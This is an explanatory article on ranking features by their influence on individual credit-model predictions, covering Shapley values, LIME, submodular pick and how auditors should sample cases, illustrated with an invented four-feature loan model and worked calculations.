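# Ranking features by their influence on individual predictions: how selected cases are explained and what the rankings can tell an auditor

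## What a per-case ranking is, and the loan example used throughout

A per-case ranking is a list of the inputs to a predictive model, ordered by how much each one moved the model's output for a single case. For a loan applicant whom a bank's model rates as a poor risk, the list might put a missed payment first and recent applications for credit elsewhere second. Researchers call such lists "local explanations" or "feature attributions". Lenders use them when telling applicants why they were declined. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two other users: a clinician who wants to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer trying to find the cause of a wrong prediction. All of them need the ranking to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the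 model behaves in that case. An unfaithful ranking can lead the clinician to trust a diagnosis on the wrong grounds, or the developer to fix the wrong thing.

A credit model computes a score from features, which are inputs such as utilization, the share of available credit that the applicant has in use. In the lending models that Nair, Feng and colleagues describe from their work at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), the score estimates how likely the borrower is to default within some period. The lender sets a threshold outside the model, approves applications that score at or below it and declines the rest. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) notes that a scorecard produces only a score, which the lender's threshold turns into a decision.

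Statisticians usually write such a score in log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, lower probabilities have negative log-odds, and a higher value is worse for the applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which information about an applicant's revolving credit raises the probability of default from 10 to 20 percent. The odds go from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80, a factor of 2.25, so the log-odds rise by log(2.25) = 0.81. Log-odds are convenient because many credit models add up their terms on this scale, so a term adds the same amount whatever the applicant's starting risk, though not the same number of percentage points. The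 choice of scale can also affect a ranking. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) reports that the relative importance of two features can change when one explains the probability or the yes/no decision instead of the log-odds.

### The loan model

The following loan model is invented, with numbers simple enough to check by hand. It has four yes/no features: a short credit history, high utilization, a past delinquency (a late or missed payment) and recent inquiries (lenders' requests to see the applicant's credit file, usually a sign that she has been applying for credit elsewhere). An applicant with none of the four has a score of −4.0, a risk of just under 2 percent. A past delinquency adds 1.2 and recent inquiries add 1.0. A short history and high utilization together add 1.6, but either alone adds nothing. The lender declines every application with a score above −1.7, a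 risk of about 15 percent.

| Short history and high utilization together | Past delinquency | Recent inquiries | Score | Risk of default | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −4.0 | 1.8% | approve |
| no | no | yes | −3.0 | 4.7% | approve |
| no | yes | no | −2.8 | 5.7% | approve |
| yes | no | no | −2.4 | 8.3% | approve |
| no | yes | yes | −1.8 | 14.2% | approve |
| yes | no | yes | −1.4 | 19.8% | decline |
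| yes | yes | no | −1.2 | 23.1% | decline |
| yes | yes | yes | −0.2 | 45.0% | decline |

The applicant has all four features. Her score is −4.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2, a risk of 45 percent, and the lender declines her.

A feature's contribution (many papers say "attribution") is the part of a score that a method assigns to that feature. The formula directly gives contributions of 1.2 for the delinquency and 1.0 for the inquiries. The remaining 1.6 belongs to a pair of features, and a ranking of single features has to divide it between them. How it is divided can change the ranking, even for the same model and applicant. Utilization would rank first if it received all 1.6, but both features would rank below the inquiries if they shared it equally, at 0.8 each.

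An interaction is an effect that appears only when features occur together. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates interactions from standalone effects by running the model on two kinds of mixed record. The first kind takes one feature from the case and everything else from a background record, and the second takes one feature from the background record and everything else from the case. If the background is the applicant with none of the four features, who scores −4.0, the delinquency adds 1.2 in both tests. High utilization adds nothing to the background score, but it adds 1.6 when combined with the case's other three features, which give −1.8 without it.

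Poon (2012) reports in *What Lenders See*, her history of the scorecard, that in the 1970s an executive of the retailer Montgomery Ward assured Congress that under credit scoring "no single characteristic can be the sole determinant for credit denial". His claim holds in the table, where no feature alone takes any applicant over the threshold. But every declined applicant in the table has high utilization, and this applicant would have passed if hers had not been high.

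### Importance for one case and for a population

"Feature importance" often refers to how much a feature matters to a model over a whole population, rather than to a single prediction. *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)* (2020) distinguishes a global explanation, which is one list of numbers for the entire dataset, from a local explanation, which gives each record its own list. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) describes permutation importance as a popular global measure. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions become.

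The two kinds of list can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose that 20 percent of the lender's applicants have a past delinquency and 5 percent combine a short history with high utilization. Averaged over all applicants, the delinquency adds 0.20 × 1.2 = 0.24 to the score and the pair adds 0.05 × 1.6 = 0.08, so the delinquency looks three times as important. But for the declined applicant the pair counts for more, because it adds 1.6 to the score and the delinquency adds 1.2.

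Something similar happens with real scores. FICO, the company whose scores most American lenders use, publishes general weights for five categories of information, with payment history at 35 percent and length of history at only 15. St. John (2003), in *Consumer Understanding and Awareness of the Credit Granting Process*, written testimony for the same company, then called Fair Isaac, warned that such weights hold for the general population and that it was "impossible to say exactly how important any single factor is" for a given person. For somebody new to credit, the age of the accounts may well come first, as the company's consumer site explains in myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*

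In older scorecards, a feature's influence varied less from one file to another. The points card in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) gives 21 fewer points to an applicant with utilization above 59.4 percent than to one at 26.3 percent or below, whatever else is in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov likewise observe that a conventional scorecard gives utilization of 85 percent the same value in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file with recent overdue accounts. In the models they study, which combine many small decision trees, the effect can vary with the rest of the file, as it does in the invented loan model.

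An analyst can build a population list by averaging case lists. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) defines "local-global consistency" as the condition that a feature's global importance is the expected value of its local importances. Even when this condition holds, an analyst can't recover the reasons for one decision from the average.

### From points cards to methods for any model

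Per-case rankings began with scorecards that a clerk could add up by hand at a counter. Fair Isaac started selling them to American finance companies in the late 1950s. The clerk asked each question, looked up the points for the answer on a printed table, and added up the total. Poon found that the designers aimed for ten to twelve questions and used only addition, because multiplying on the spot proved troublesome. Anyone can see from such a card how many points an applicant lost on each answer. On a sample card from a 1977 company newsletter, an applicant with no bad marks at the credit bureau gets 16 points and one with two or more gets −40, while up to one recent inquiry brings 10 points and four or more bring −10. Compared with the better answers, an applicant with both problems lost 56 points for the bad marks and 20 for the inquiries, so the bad marks rank first. St. John told the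 Senate that lenders had always received the top four reasons with every score, in order of importance. Lenders receive these reasons as short codes. A vendor's copy of the list, Xactus' *FICO Classic Reason Codes* (2025), includes the same four reasons as the loan example: delinquency, a payment history too new to rate, too many inquiries, and high balances against credit limits.

Reading off the points works because a scorecard only adds them up. Nair and colleagues show that in any additive model, a feature's contribution is what it adds to the applicant's score minus what it adds to the score of a reference profile used for comparison. A model with many interactions between features has no such points to read. Computer scientists then developed general methods that need only the model's outputs. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple model near the case, and SHAP, from 2017, uses the Shapley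 value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Nair and colleagues adapted a variant of the Shapley approach to declined loans in 2022. Lenders kept their older vocabulary, however. The "principal reasons" that American lenders must give come from law, not computer science, as *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out, and neither the statutes nor the regulation define them well.

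### Who asks, and for what

The applicant wants to know why the lender turned her down and what she could change. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a 1976 passage in which Congress expected consumers to benefit from learning the reason, such as a recent change of job or an already overextended budget. But the reason may not help her decide what to do next, because a feature she can't change, such as a past delinquency, can rank high.

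A developer may want to know whether the model is broken. Suppose a borrower with the same four features repays without trouble, and the developer looks into the high score. One good borrower proves little, because at a risk of 45 percent more than half of such people repay. But the ranking shows 1.0 for recent inquiries, and when she checks that field, she finds that it also counts people's requests to see their own credit file, which FICO scores leave out. The ranking helped her find this fault, but she needs more cases to learn how many other scores the fault has affected.

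The auditor, who may work for a regulator or for the bank itself, asks whether the decision was proper. Sometimes the contributions are enough to answer that. At congressional hearings in 1975, an official of the Federal Trade Commission described a finance company's scoring guide that gave white applicants seven points, applicants of Spanish origin four and black applicants none. According to Poon, the company, Household Finance, replied that it had used the guide briefly, as a test, and had dropped it in 1970. An auditor with that guide could have seen without further analysis that race affected the score. The invented loan model has no feature for race, and an auditor can learn much less from its ranking. A short credit history might carry information about something the lender is not allowed to consider, and whether the lender treated this applicant properly depends partly on how it treated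 others.

### What lies outside the score

The ranking describes the model's score, but a lending decision also depends on other things, such as the lender's threshold. If the lender moved its threshold from −1.7 to 0, it would approve the applicant, but every feature's contribution would stay the same. According to myFICO, people with FICO scores in the high 700s or the 800s also get reason codes, generally for characteristics on which they fall just short of the maximum points.

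A person may also review the application after it is scored. BankersOnline, a trade site, advises lenders that when an applicant easily passes the score but fails a loan officer's review, the stated reasons should come from the review. Such an override doesn't change the contributions. If an officer turned down an applicant with a delinquency and recent inquiries who had passed at −1.8, a ranking would still list their contributions of 1.2 and 1.0, even if neither feature had anything to do with the refusal.

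Policy rules can have the same effect. In the 1970s some American card issuers refused anyone over 65, saying that the card's insurance excluded them. Poon describes a retired New Jersey couple whom a card issuer invited to apply and then rejected. They had $50,000 in securities, owned their apartment outright and owed $50 to Texaco. The husband blamed his retirement, and if he was right, no ranking of score contributions would have revealed it.

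Errors in the data carry over into the ranking. Suppose the credit bureau has entered a stranger's late payment in the applicant's file. The delinquency still contributes 1.2, and the ranking accurately describes a score based on a false record. Correcting the entry would bring her score to −1.4, which is still a decline. A mistake in her credit limit that made her utilization look high would do more harm, because her correct score would be −1.8 and she would have received the loan.

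A contribution also doesn't measure what causes defaults. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes importance in a model from importance in nature with an example from genetics. A model may predict accurately from only some of the relevant genes, so a scientist who took its importance list as a complete list of those genes would miss the rest. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that in credit, utilization may add little information about default once the payment history and inquiries are known, even where it contributes heavily to the model's score. The 1.6 in the example is a fact about the lender's formula, and an auditor would need repayment records to check whether people with short histories and nearly full credit cards default more often.

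## Choosing which cases to explain

A per-case method explains whichever case the analyst gives it. The invented applicant was an obvious choice because the lender had just declined her. But a reviewer with 20,000 applications on file can't read 20,000 rankings, and what she can conclude depends on how she picks the few dozen she reads. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) use the term "budget" for the number of explanations a person is willing to look at. They mention tools such as ModelTracker, which help users pick cases and inspect the raw data and predictions. Other methods, including their own, pick cases automatically, and the reviewer sets only the budget and perhaps an error tolerance.

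### Picking cases for a reason

Bank examiners often pick files because something about them looks risky. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, calls this judgmental sampling in its examiner booklet *Sampling Methodologies* (2020) and lists customer complaints among the things to consider. A complaint can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for. If an applicant writes that she has never paid late, but the ranking for her application puts a delinquency first, the reviewer can ask the credit bureau where the entry came from. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common a fault is, because people who got their loans seldom complain and many declined applicants don't know they have grounds to. Once the reviewer understands a fault, she may not need a sample. For example, if the inquiries field wrongly counts people's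 requests to see their own files, an analyst can correct the field, rescore every application and count the decisions that change.

A developer is more likely to start from the model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. They then showed people ten of its predictions on other photographs. Eight were correct, but in those eight the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, so the classifier could have been using either the animal or the background. The two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without it, showed that it was using the background.

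Errors are harder to find in lending, because the lender can see which approved borrowers default but rarely learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid. Even a default doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error, since about one in seven borrowers approved at a score of −1.8 will default if the model is exactly right. The developer therefore has to compare the defaulters' feature rankings with those of borrowers who had similar scores and repaid.

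To learn which features decide close cases, a reviewer selects cases just above and just below the threshold. In the loan example these are the applicant at −1.8, whom the lender approves despite a delinquency and recent inquiries, and the applicant at −1.4, whom it declines for a short history, high utilization and recent inquiries. Examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank supervisor, use a broader definition of a close case. The FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending* (2025) counts a denial as marginal if the applicant nearly met the requirement named in the denial letter, but also if the lender refused her unusually fast or for a serious-looking problem that she could easily have solved. In its example, an applicant has a debt ratio of 50 percent against a guideline of 36 percent, but her application lists enough assets to pay off the excess debt. Her score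 might be far from the threshold, so a review of close scores could miss her. Such a review will also miss a creditworthy applicant if a large error in her data moves her score far past the threshold.

Matched pairs help a reviewer find the cause of a difference in treatment. Two applicants with the same value for every feature in the model have the same score and the same contributions, so if the lender approved only one of them, the reason lies outside the score, perhaps in a loan officer's override or a change of threshold between the two decisions. A pair that differs in a single feature shows the effect of that feature. For example, an applicant with a short history, recent inquiries and low utilization passes with a score of −3.0, while an otherwise identical applicant with high utilization fails with a score of −1.4. Few real files match this closely, so the reviewer has to decide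 how much difference to tolerate. FDIC examiners looking for discrimination compare marginal denials in one group with marginal approvals in another.

Examining cases picked in these ways can reveal that a fault exists, but not how common it is. In a hypothetical example in the OCC booklet, examiners check whether a bank should still be counting the interest on 100 troubled loans as income. They pick 24 loans, including all four in the two riskiest categories, and find errors in five, or 21 percent of the sample. Four of those five are the riskiest loans, which make up a sixth of the sample but only 4 percent of the population. The examiners may report finding five errors in the 24 loans, but they may not use the result to estimate the error rate among the 100.

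### Random samples

To estimate how common a fault is, a reviewer needs a random sample, in which every application has the same chance of selection. If a fault affects a share p of the applications, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If a fault affects 2 percent of applications, a reviewer who samples 60 has about a 30 percent chance (0.98^60) of missing it entirely.

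The same formula gives an upper bound on how common a fault is when the sample shows none. Suppose the reviewer finds no fault in 60 random cases. If a fraction p of all applications had the fault, the chance of such a sample would be (1 − p)^60, which equals 0.05 when p = 0.049. She can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the fault affects no more than about 5 percent of applications. The 95 percent means that a reviewer who always worked this way would set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. If one of the 60 cases does show the fault, the upper bound rises to about 7.7 percent.

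To choose a sample size in advance, she solves for n instead. For a confidence level C, the formula in the OCC booklet is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of applications with the fault | Chance that 60 random cases all miss it | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 3% | 16% | 99 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |

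The number of applications on file doesn't appear in the formula, so 149 random cases are enough whether there are 20,000 applications or two million. The booklet requires examiners to fix the confidence level and the rate they want to rule out before they select any cases, because changing either afterwards would invalidate the calculation.

The table also assumes that the reviewer recognizes the fault in every case that has it. Suppose a model improperly uses postcode in 2 percent of applications, but the reviewer sees only the top four features of each ranking, and postcode is among them in half of those cases. The fault is then visible in only 1 percent of applications, and she needs to review 299 cases instead of 149.

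A bound applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the sample. If the lender declines one application in ten, 60 random applications will include about six declines, too few to show much about how the model treats declined applicants. She can instead draw all 60 cases from the declines, so that the bound of about 5 percent applies to them. The OCC booklet suggests a similar sample of loans that the bank approved despite scores that failed the cutoff, to test whether these overrides follow the bank's policy.

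Sampling by group works in the same way. In another OCC example, a bank makes 12,000 loans through one channel, 5,000 through another and 3,000 through a third. The examiners sample 18, 8 and 5 loans, roughly in proportion to each channel's size, and find two that break the bank's lending policy, both from the third channel. They can state with 95 percent confidence that at most about 20 percent of all the loans break the policy. Five loans are too few for a separate conclusion about the third channel, so if the examiners are concerned about it, they can draw a new sample from that channel alone.

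FDIC examiners use larger samples when comparing groups for discrimination. If a lender has denied more than 150 applicants from a protected group, they review between 75 and 150 of those denials. Because they select the files by judgment, the results can help examiners assess whether the lender treated similar applicants differently, but can't be used to estimate a rate for the whole population.

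### Submodular pick

When a reviewer can examine only a few cases, a random sample consists mostly of common kinds of case, and the same two features may top ranking after ranking. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called submodular pick, which chooses varied cases that together display as many of the important features as possible. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class it as a way of explaining a whole model through representative examples.

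The method first explains every case in the pool with LIME. It puts the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the absolute value of feature j's contribution in case i, so a feature that lowers the risk counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount.

Each feature then gets an importance weight, which for data such as text is the square root of its column total: I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij). Features that matter in many cases get more weight, but less than proportionally, so a feature with 100 times the total of another gets ten times the weight. The coverage of a set of cases is the sum of the weights of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each feature counted once.

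The aim is to find the set of cases with the highest coverage within the budget. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Submodular pick therefore uses a greedy method, which starts with the case that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most until the budget runs out.

Greedy choice can miss the best set of size B, but it always reaches at least 63 percent of that set's coverage. At each step, adding every case in the best set would close the whole gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of those cases would close at least 1/B of it. The greedy step adds at least as much coverage as that case would. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best coverage, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The guarantee is stronger for small budgets,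 as *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) makes explicit. With a budget of two, it is 75 percent.

Suppose a lender's model uses the four features of the loan example plus postcode, and a reviewer has time to read two of six explanations. To keep the sums simple, each entry in the table of contributions is 1 if the explanation includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Delinquency and utilization each appear in three explanations and get a weight of √3 ≈ 1.73. Inquiries appear in two and get √2 ≈ 1.41. History and postcode each appear in one and get 1.

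| Case | Features named in the explanation | Coverage on its own | Added coverage once case 1 is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delinquency, utilization | 3.46 | – |
| 2 | delinquency, utilization | 3.46 | 0 |
| 3 | delinquency, inquiries | 3.15 | 1.41 |
| 4 | utilization, history | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| 5 | inquiries | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 6 | postcode | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The greedy method takes case 1, which ties with case 2, and then case 3 or case 5, for a total coverage of 4.88. The best pair is cases 3 and 4, which cover everything except postcode and reach 5.88. The greedy pair therefore achieves 83 percent of the maximum, well above the method's guarantee. But neither pair includes case 6, which an auditor would probably want to see most, because a postcode can carry information about race. Two cases drawn at random would include case 6 one time in three.

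A larger budget can cover more features. With three picks, history and postcode tie for the last place, and with four the greedy method covers every feature. Each greedy pick adds at least one new feature until none are left, so a budget equal to the number of features is always enough to cover every feature that appears in the explanations. But real models may have hundreds of features, and LIME's explanations usually name only a few of them. A feature that appears in no explanation has no entry in the table, so the method can't cover it with any budget.

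Coverage also doesn't measure whether a feature affects predictions as it should from one case to the next. Once the reviewer has seen utilization raise one applicant's risk, showing her another case in which it lowers the risk does not increase coverage of that feature.

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues compared submodular pick with random choice in a simulation. They planted ten meaningless features in a set of product reviews and trained pairs of text classifiers that looked equally accurate on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. A simulated reviewer marked every planted feature in the explanations it received and chose the classifier that relied less on those features. Across 800 runs, it chose the better classifier more often with submodular pick than with random choice, especially when it received explanations of only a few cases.

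Online workers, 100 for each version of the test, also judged two classifiers that separated writing about Christianity from writing about atheism. One classifier had learned from accidents of its training data, such as words in message headers. It scored higher than the other on test data from the same source (94.0 percent against 88.6) but lower on web pages from elsewhere (57.3 percent against 69.0). Workers who read explanations of six documents identified the better classifier more reliably when submodular pick had chosen the documents. In a further experiment, workers deleted words they thought the classifier should ignore. They removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random choice, and the classifiers trained without those words were more accurate in the submodular pick group.

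The faults in these experiments were common. Each planted feature appeared in 10 to 20 percent of the training texts, and "Posting", one of the misleading header words, appeared in 22 percent. The results are good evidence that coverage finds frequent faults with a small budget, but they don't show whether it would find a fault that affects one application in fifty.

### Explaining groups of cases

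*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar, 2018) offers a middle ground between ranking features for a single case and averaging over all cases. It divides the cases into regions with similar scores and features, and fits a simple linear model to each. Each region then has its own list of feature importances, and a reviewer can take a representative case from each. For example, a lender's newer customers whose credit cards are near their limits might form one region, where utilization ranks high, while its long-standing customers might form another, where utilization hardly matters.

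Seppäläinen and colleagues start from several hundred individual explanations and keep a handful. Each of these explanations is a small model that can also make predictions for other cases. It covers a case if its prediction is within a user-set tolerance of the complex model's output. A greedy procedure like the one above then selects explanations that cover many cases, fit them closely, or both. In the results they highlight from tests on twelve datasets, five selected explanations matched the complex model about as well as the full 500 did, and better than five chosen at random. On Adult, a standard set of census records, the method fitted at least as well as submodular pick.

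An auditor may learn more from the cases that the chosen explanations fail to fit. Seppäläinen and colleagues suggest treating these cases as possible outliers, and the applicant with the postcode explanation could well be one of them. The average error can't replace a list of these cases, because it can be low even when many cases fit poorly. On the Adult data, a single linear model for all cases had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of local explanations, but it fit only about 60 percent of cases within the tolerance.

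The greedy coverage rule remains in use. *L2GTX* (2026) applies it to time-series models, selecting cases that show the most important patterns over time, up to a budget the user sets. A rare pattern with a low weight still appears only if the budget is large enough.

### When the lender chooses the cases

A lender that chooses which cases a reviewer sees can mislead her even if every explanation is accurate. Suppose it has declined 10,000 applicants and postcode contributed to 200 of their scores. It sends her rankings for 60 of the other 9,800, and she could recompute them all without finding an error. A random sample of 60 would have had a 70 percent chance of including at least one of the 200. The chance of missing every affected case is (1 − p)^n only if each of the n draws has a chance p of hitting one. The OCC accordingly warns examiners that they can infer nothing about the population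 if they take the sample size from its table but pick the items by judgment.

A manager at the lender who chooses clear, typical files for a demonstration will leave out the odd ones, even without intending to deceive anyone.

The lender can manipulate random draws too. If a fault affects 2 percent of cases, the lender can hide it by drawing samples of 60 until one contains no affected cases, which takes only three or four attempts on average. It can also trim the list before drawing, for instance by leaving out applications that came through brokers. Submodular pick doesn't prevent trimming, because it can select only from the cases in its pool.

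The FDIC faces this problem when a bank has reviewed its own lending and wants examiners to rely on the results. The examiners ask whether the bank chose its files at random or focused on marginal applicants. They also re-check 10 percent of the files the bank reviewed, up to 50 per group. A bank that reviewed 250 files from the comparison group and 75 from a protected group can expect them to re-check 25 and seven, respectively. The examiners can find data that the bank recorded wrongly this way, but not awkward files that it left out, because they re-check only files that the bank included in its review.

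It is safest for the reviewer to draw the sample herself from a complete list of applications. She can check the list's length against another record, such as the lender's count of decision letters. The OCC tells examiners to keep a copy of the random numbers they used so that someone else can repeat the selection. If the lender has to draw the sample, it could settle the list, sample size and source of random numbers beforehand and give them to the reviewer. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of a lender that picks the most flattering of several explanations for one case. It finds that an outside auditor could seldom detect this afterwards, even with full access to the procedure, and recommends prioritizing standard, reproducible procedures over later detection.

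## Computing each feature's contribution

Once a reviewer has picked a case, she needs each feature's contribution. This is easy to compute in an additive model, such as a points card, by comparing the case with a reference, which can be an applicant, a profile or a population. If a feature's term is linear, its contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the reference's value. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for every recent inquiry. For an applicant with three inquiries and a reference with one, the contribution is 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. If the term is a curve, the contribution is the curve's height at the case's value minus its height at the reference's value.

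The invented loan model is not additive. Its formula is

score = −4.0 + 1.6hu + 1.2d + 1.0i,

where h, u, d and i stand for a short history, high utilization, a delinquency and recent inquiries. Each is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if she doesn't. The reference in this section is the applicant with none of the four problems, who scores −4.0. The declined applicant scores −0.2, so the contributions have to account for a difference of 3.8. Delinquency and inquiries account for 1.2 and 1.0 of this, which leaves the 1.6 that history and utilization add together.

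One way to divide the 1.6 is to change the reference's features to the applicant's values one at a time. If history changes first, the score stays the same, and changing utilization then adds the full 1.6. If utilization changes first, the change in history adds the 1.6 instead. Both orders end at the same score, and nothing in the formula favors either. Nair and colleagues propose averaging them, which gives each feature (0 + 1.6) / 2 = 0.8. When two features don't interact, the order makes no difference and the average equals the ordinary additive answer.

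### The Shapley value

The Shapley value extends this averaging to any number of features. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for players in a game, and here the features take the place of the players. For every possible order, the analyst switches the features one by one from the reference's values to the case's and records how much the score changes at each switch. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders.

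Four features have 24 orders, and many of them repeat the same comparison. The usual formula groups them. For a model with M features, the contribution of feature k is

φ_k = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and k) − f(S) ].

S is a set of features that doesn't include k, |S| is the number of features in it, and the sum runs over all such sets. f(S) is the score of a record that has the case's values for the features in S and the reference's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before k. For utilization the calculation looks like this:

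| Features already switched | Share of orders | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| delinquency | 1/12 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 0 |
| inquiries | 1/12 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| delinquency, inquiries | 1/12 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 0 |
| history | 1/12 | −4.0 | −2.4 | 1.6 |
| history, delinquency | 1/12 | −2.8 | −1.2 | 1.6 |
| history, inquiries | 1/12 | −3.0 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
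| history, delinquency, inquiries | 1/4 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 |

The rows that include history make up half of the orders, so utilization contributes 0.8. By the same reasoning, history also contributes 0.8. Delinquency adds 1.2 and inquiries add 1.0 regardless of which features come before them. Delinquency therefore ranks first and inquiries second, with history and utilization tied for third. The four contributions sum to 3.8.

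Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. The contributions must add up to the difference between the case's score and the reference score. Two features that have the same effect in every combination must get equal contributions. A feature that never changes the score must get zero. If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in the two models.

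The 1.6 is split evenly because of the equal-treatment condition, and someone could reasonably object to that condition. A loan officer could argue that a short history is just a fact about a young borrower, and that her nearly full credit cards made it dangerous, so utilization should carry most of the 1.6. The proof doesn't show that he is wrong, only that any rule dividing the 1.6 his way must break one of the conditions. The proof also takes f(S) as given, and the contributions change if the analyst fills in the unswitched features differently, for instance with another reference.

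Nair and colleagues applied the method to a neural network with ten features, trained on simulated credit card data. Their reference profile had a default risk of 1.6 percent, and the lender declined anyone above 25 percent. One declined applicant had a risk of 29.4 percent, which was 3.24 above the reference in log-odds. The age of her oldest account contributed 1.93 of this difference, and inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01. Neither she nor the reference profile had anything overdue, so the three features that measure overdue debt contributed zero. In another application, with a risk of 85.8 percent, the number of accounts at least 30 days late contributed the most, 1.85, followed by the amount overdue at 1.71 and the age of the oldest account at 1.57. Total debt contributed −0.20, lowering the score slightly.

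For M features, the exact calculation needs 2^M scores, one for every combination of switched and unswitched features. The loan example needs 16 scores and the neural network needs 1,024. Nair and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about 20 features, which requires roughly a million scores. Thirty features would require more than a billion.

### LIME and the width of the neighborhood

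LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, avoids this growth by fitting a simple model near the case, known as a local surrogate. It first represents the case as a row of on/off switches. For a text, each switch might stand for one word, and turning it off deletes the word. LIME makes thousands of altered copies by turning off random sets of switches, and runs the complex model on each copy. It then weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original case. The width σ sets the size of the neighborhood. If σ is small, only copies that closely resemble the case have much influence.

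Next, the program fits a linear model to the weighted copies. To keep the explanation short, the analyst sets a maximum number of features, K. The program selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, then uses weighted least squares to estimate their coefficients, which are the features' contributions. The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model being explained, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, a laptop took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining an image classifier's prediction took about ten minutes.

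In the loan example, turning a switch off gives the feature its reference value. There are only 16 combinations, so this type of surrogate can use all of them instead of a random sample. If D² is the number of features switched off, each one multiplies a copy's weight by exp(−1/σ²).

| Width σ | Weight of a copy with one feature off | History | Utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
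| close to 0 | close to 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 5.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 5.34 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 4.54 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| unlimited | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 3.80 |

With an unlimited width, all 16 combinations count equally, and the surrogate gives the same four numbers as the Shapley value. With a width close to zero, the surrogate depends only on the applicant's own record and the four copies that each have one feature off. History and utilization then rise to 1.6 each and lead the ranking.

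This is because history affects the score only when utilization is high. Utilization is high in half of the 16 combinations, so history's average effect across them is 0.8, half its full effect of 1.6. In the copies closest to the applicant, utilization is nearly always high, so history has almost its full effect. At width σ, history and utilization each have a coefficient of 1.6 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²)). They rank first at widths below about 0.95, behind delinquency from there to about 1.4, and behind both delinquency and inquiries at greater widths.

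A short explanation exaggerates the difference. If two reviewers set K to 2 and explained the same decision from the same model, the one who chose a width of 2 would see only delinquency and inquiries, and the one who chose a width of 0.5 would see only history and utilization.

Both surrogates are valid, but they describe different things. The narrow one describes what happens when one feature changes and the rest of the applicant's file stays the same. The wide one describes an average over many mixtures of applicant and reference. The narrow coefficients can't serve as shares of the score difference between applicant and reference, because they sum to 5.4 and the difference is only 3.8. At the reference, the narrow surrogate would predict a score of −5.6 instead of −4.0. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for explaining declined loans because the declined applicant and the approved reference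 may be too far apart for one linear model to fit both.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user. In the loan example, this measure would be a poor warning. The narrowest surrogate fits its five records perfectly but is wrong by 1.6 at the reference. The equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.4 on each of the 16 scores, yet its coefficients add up to exactly the right total.

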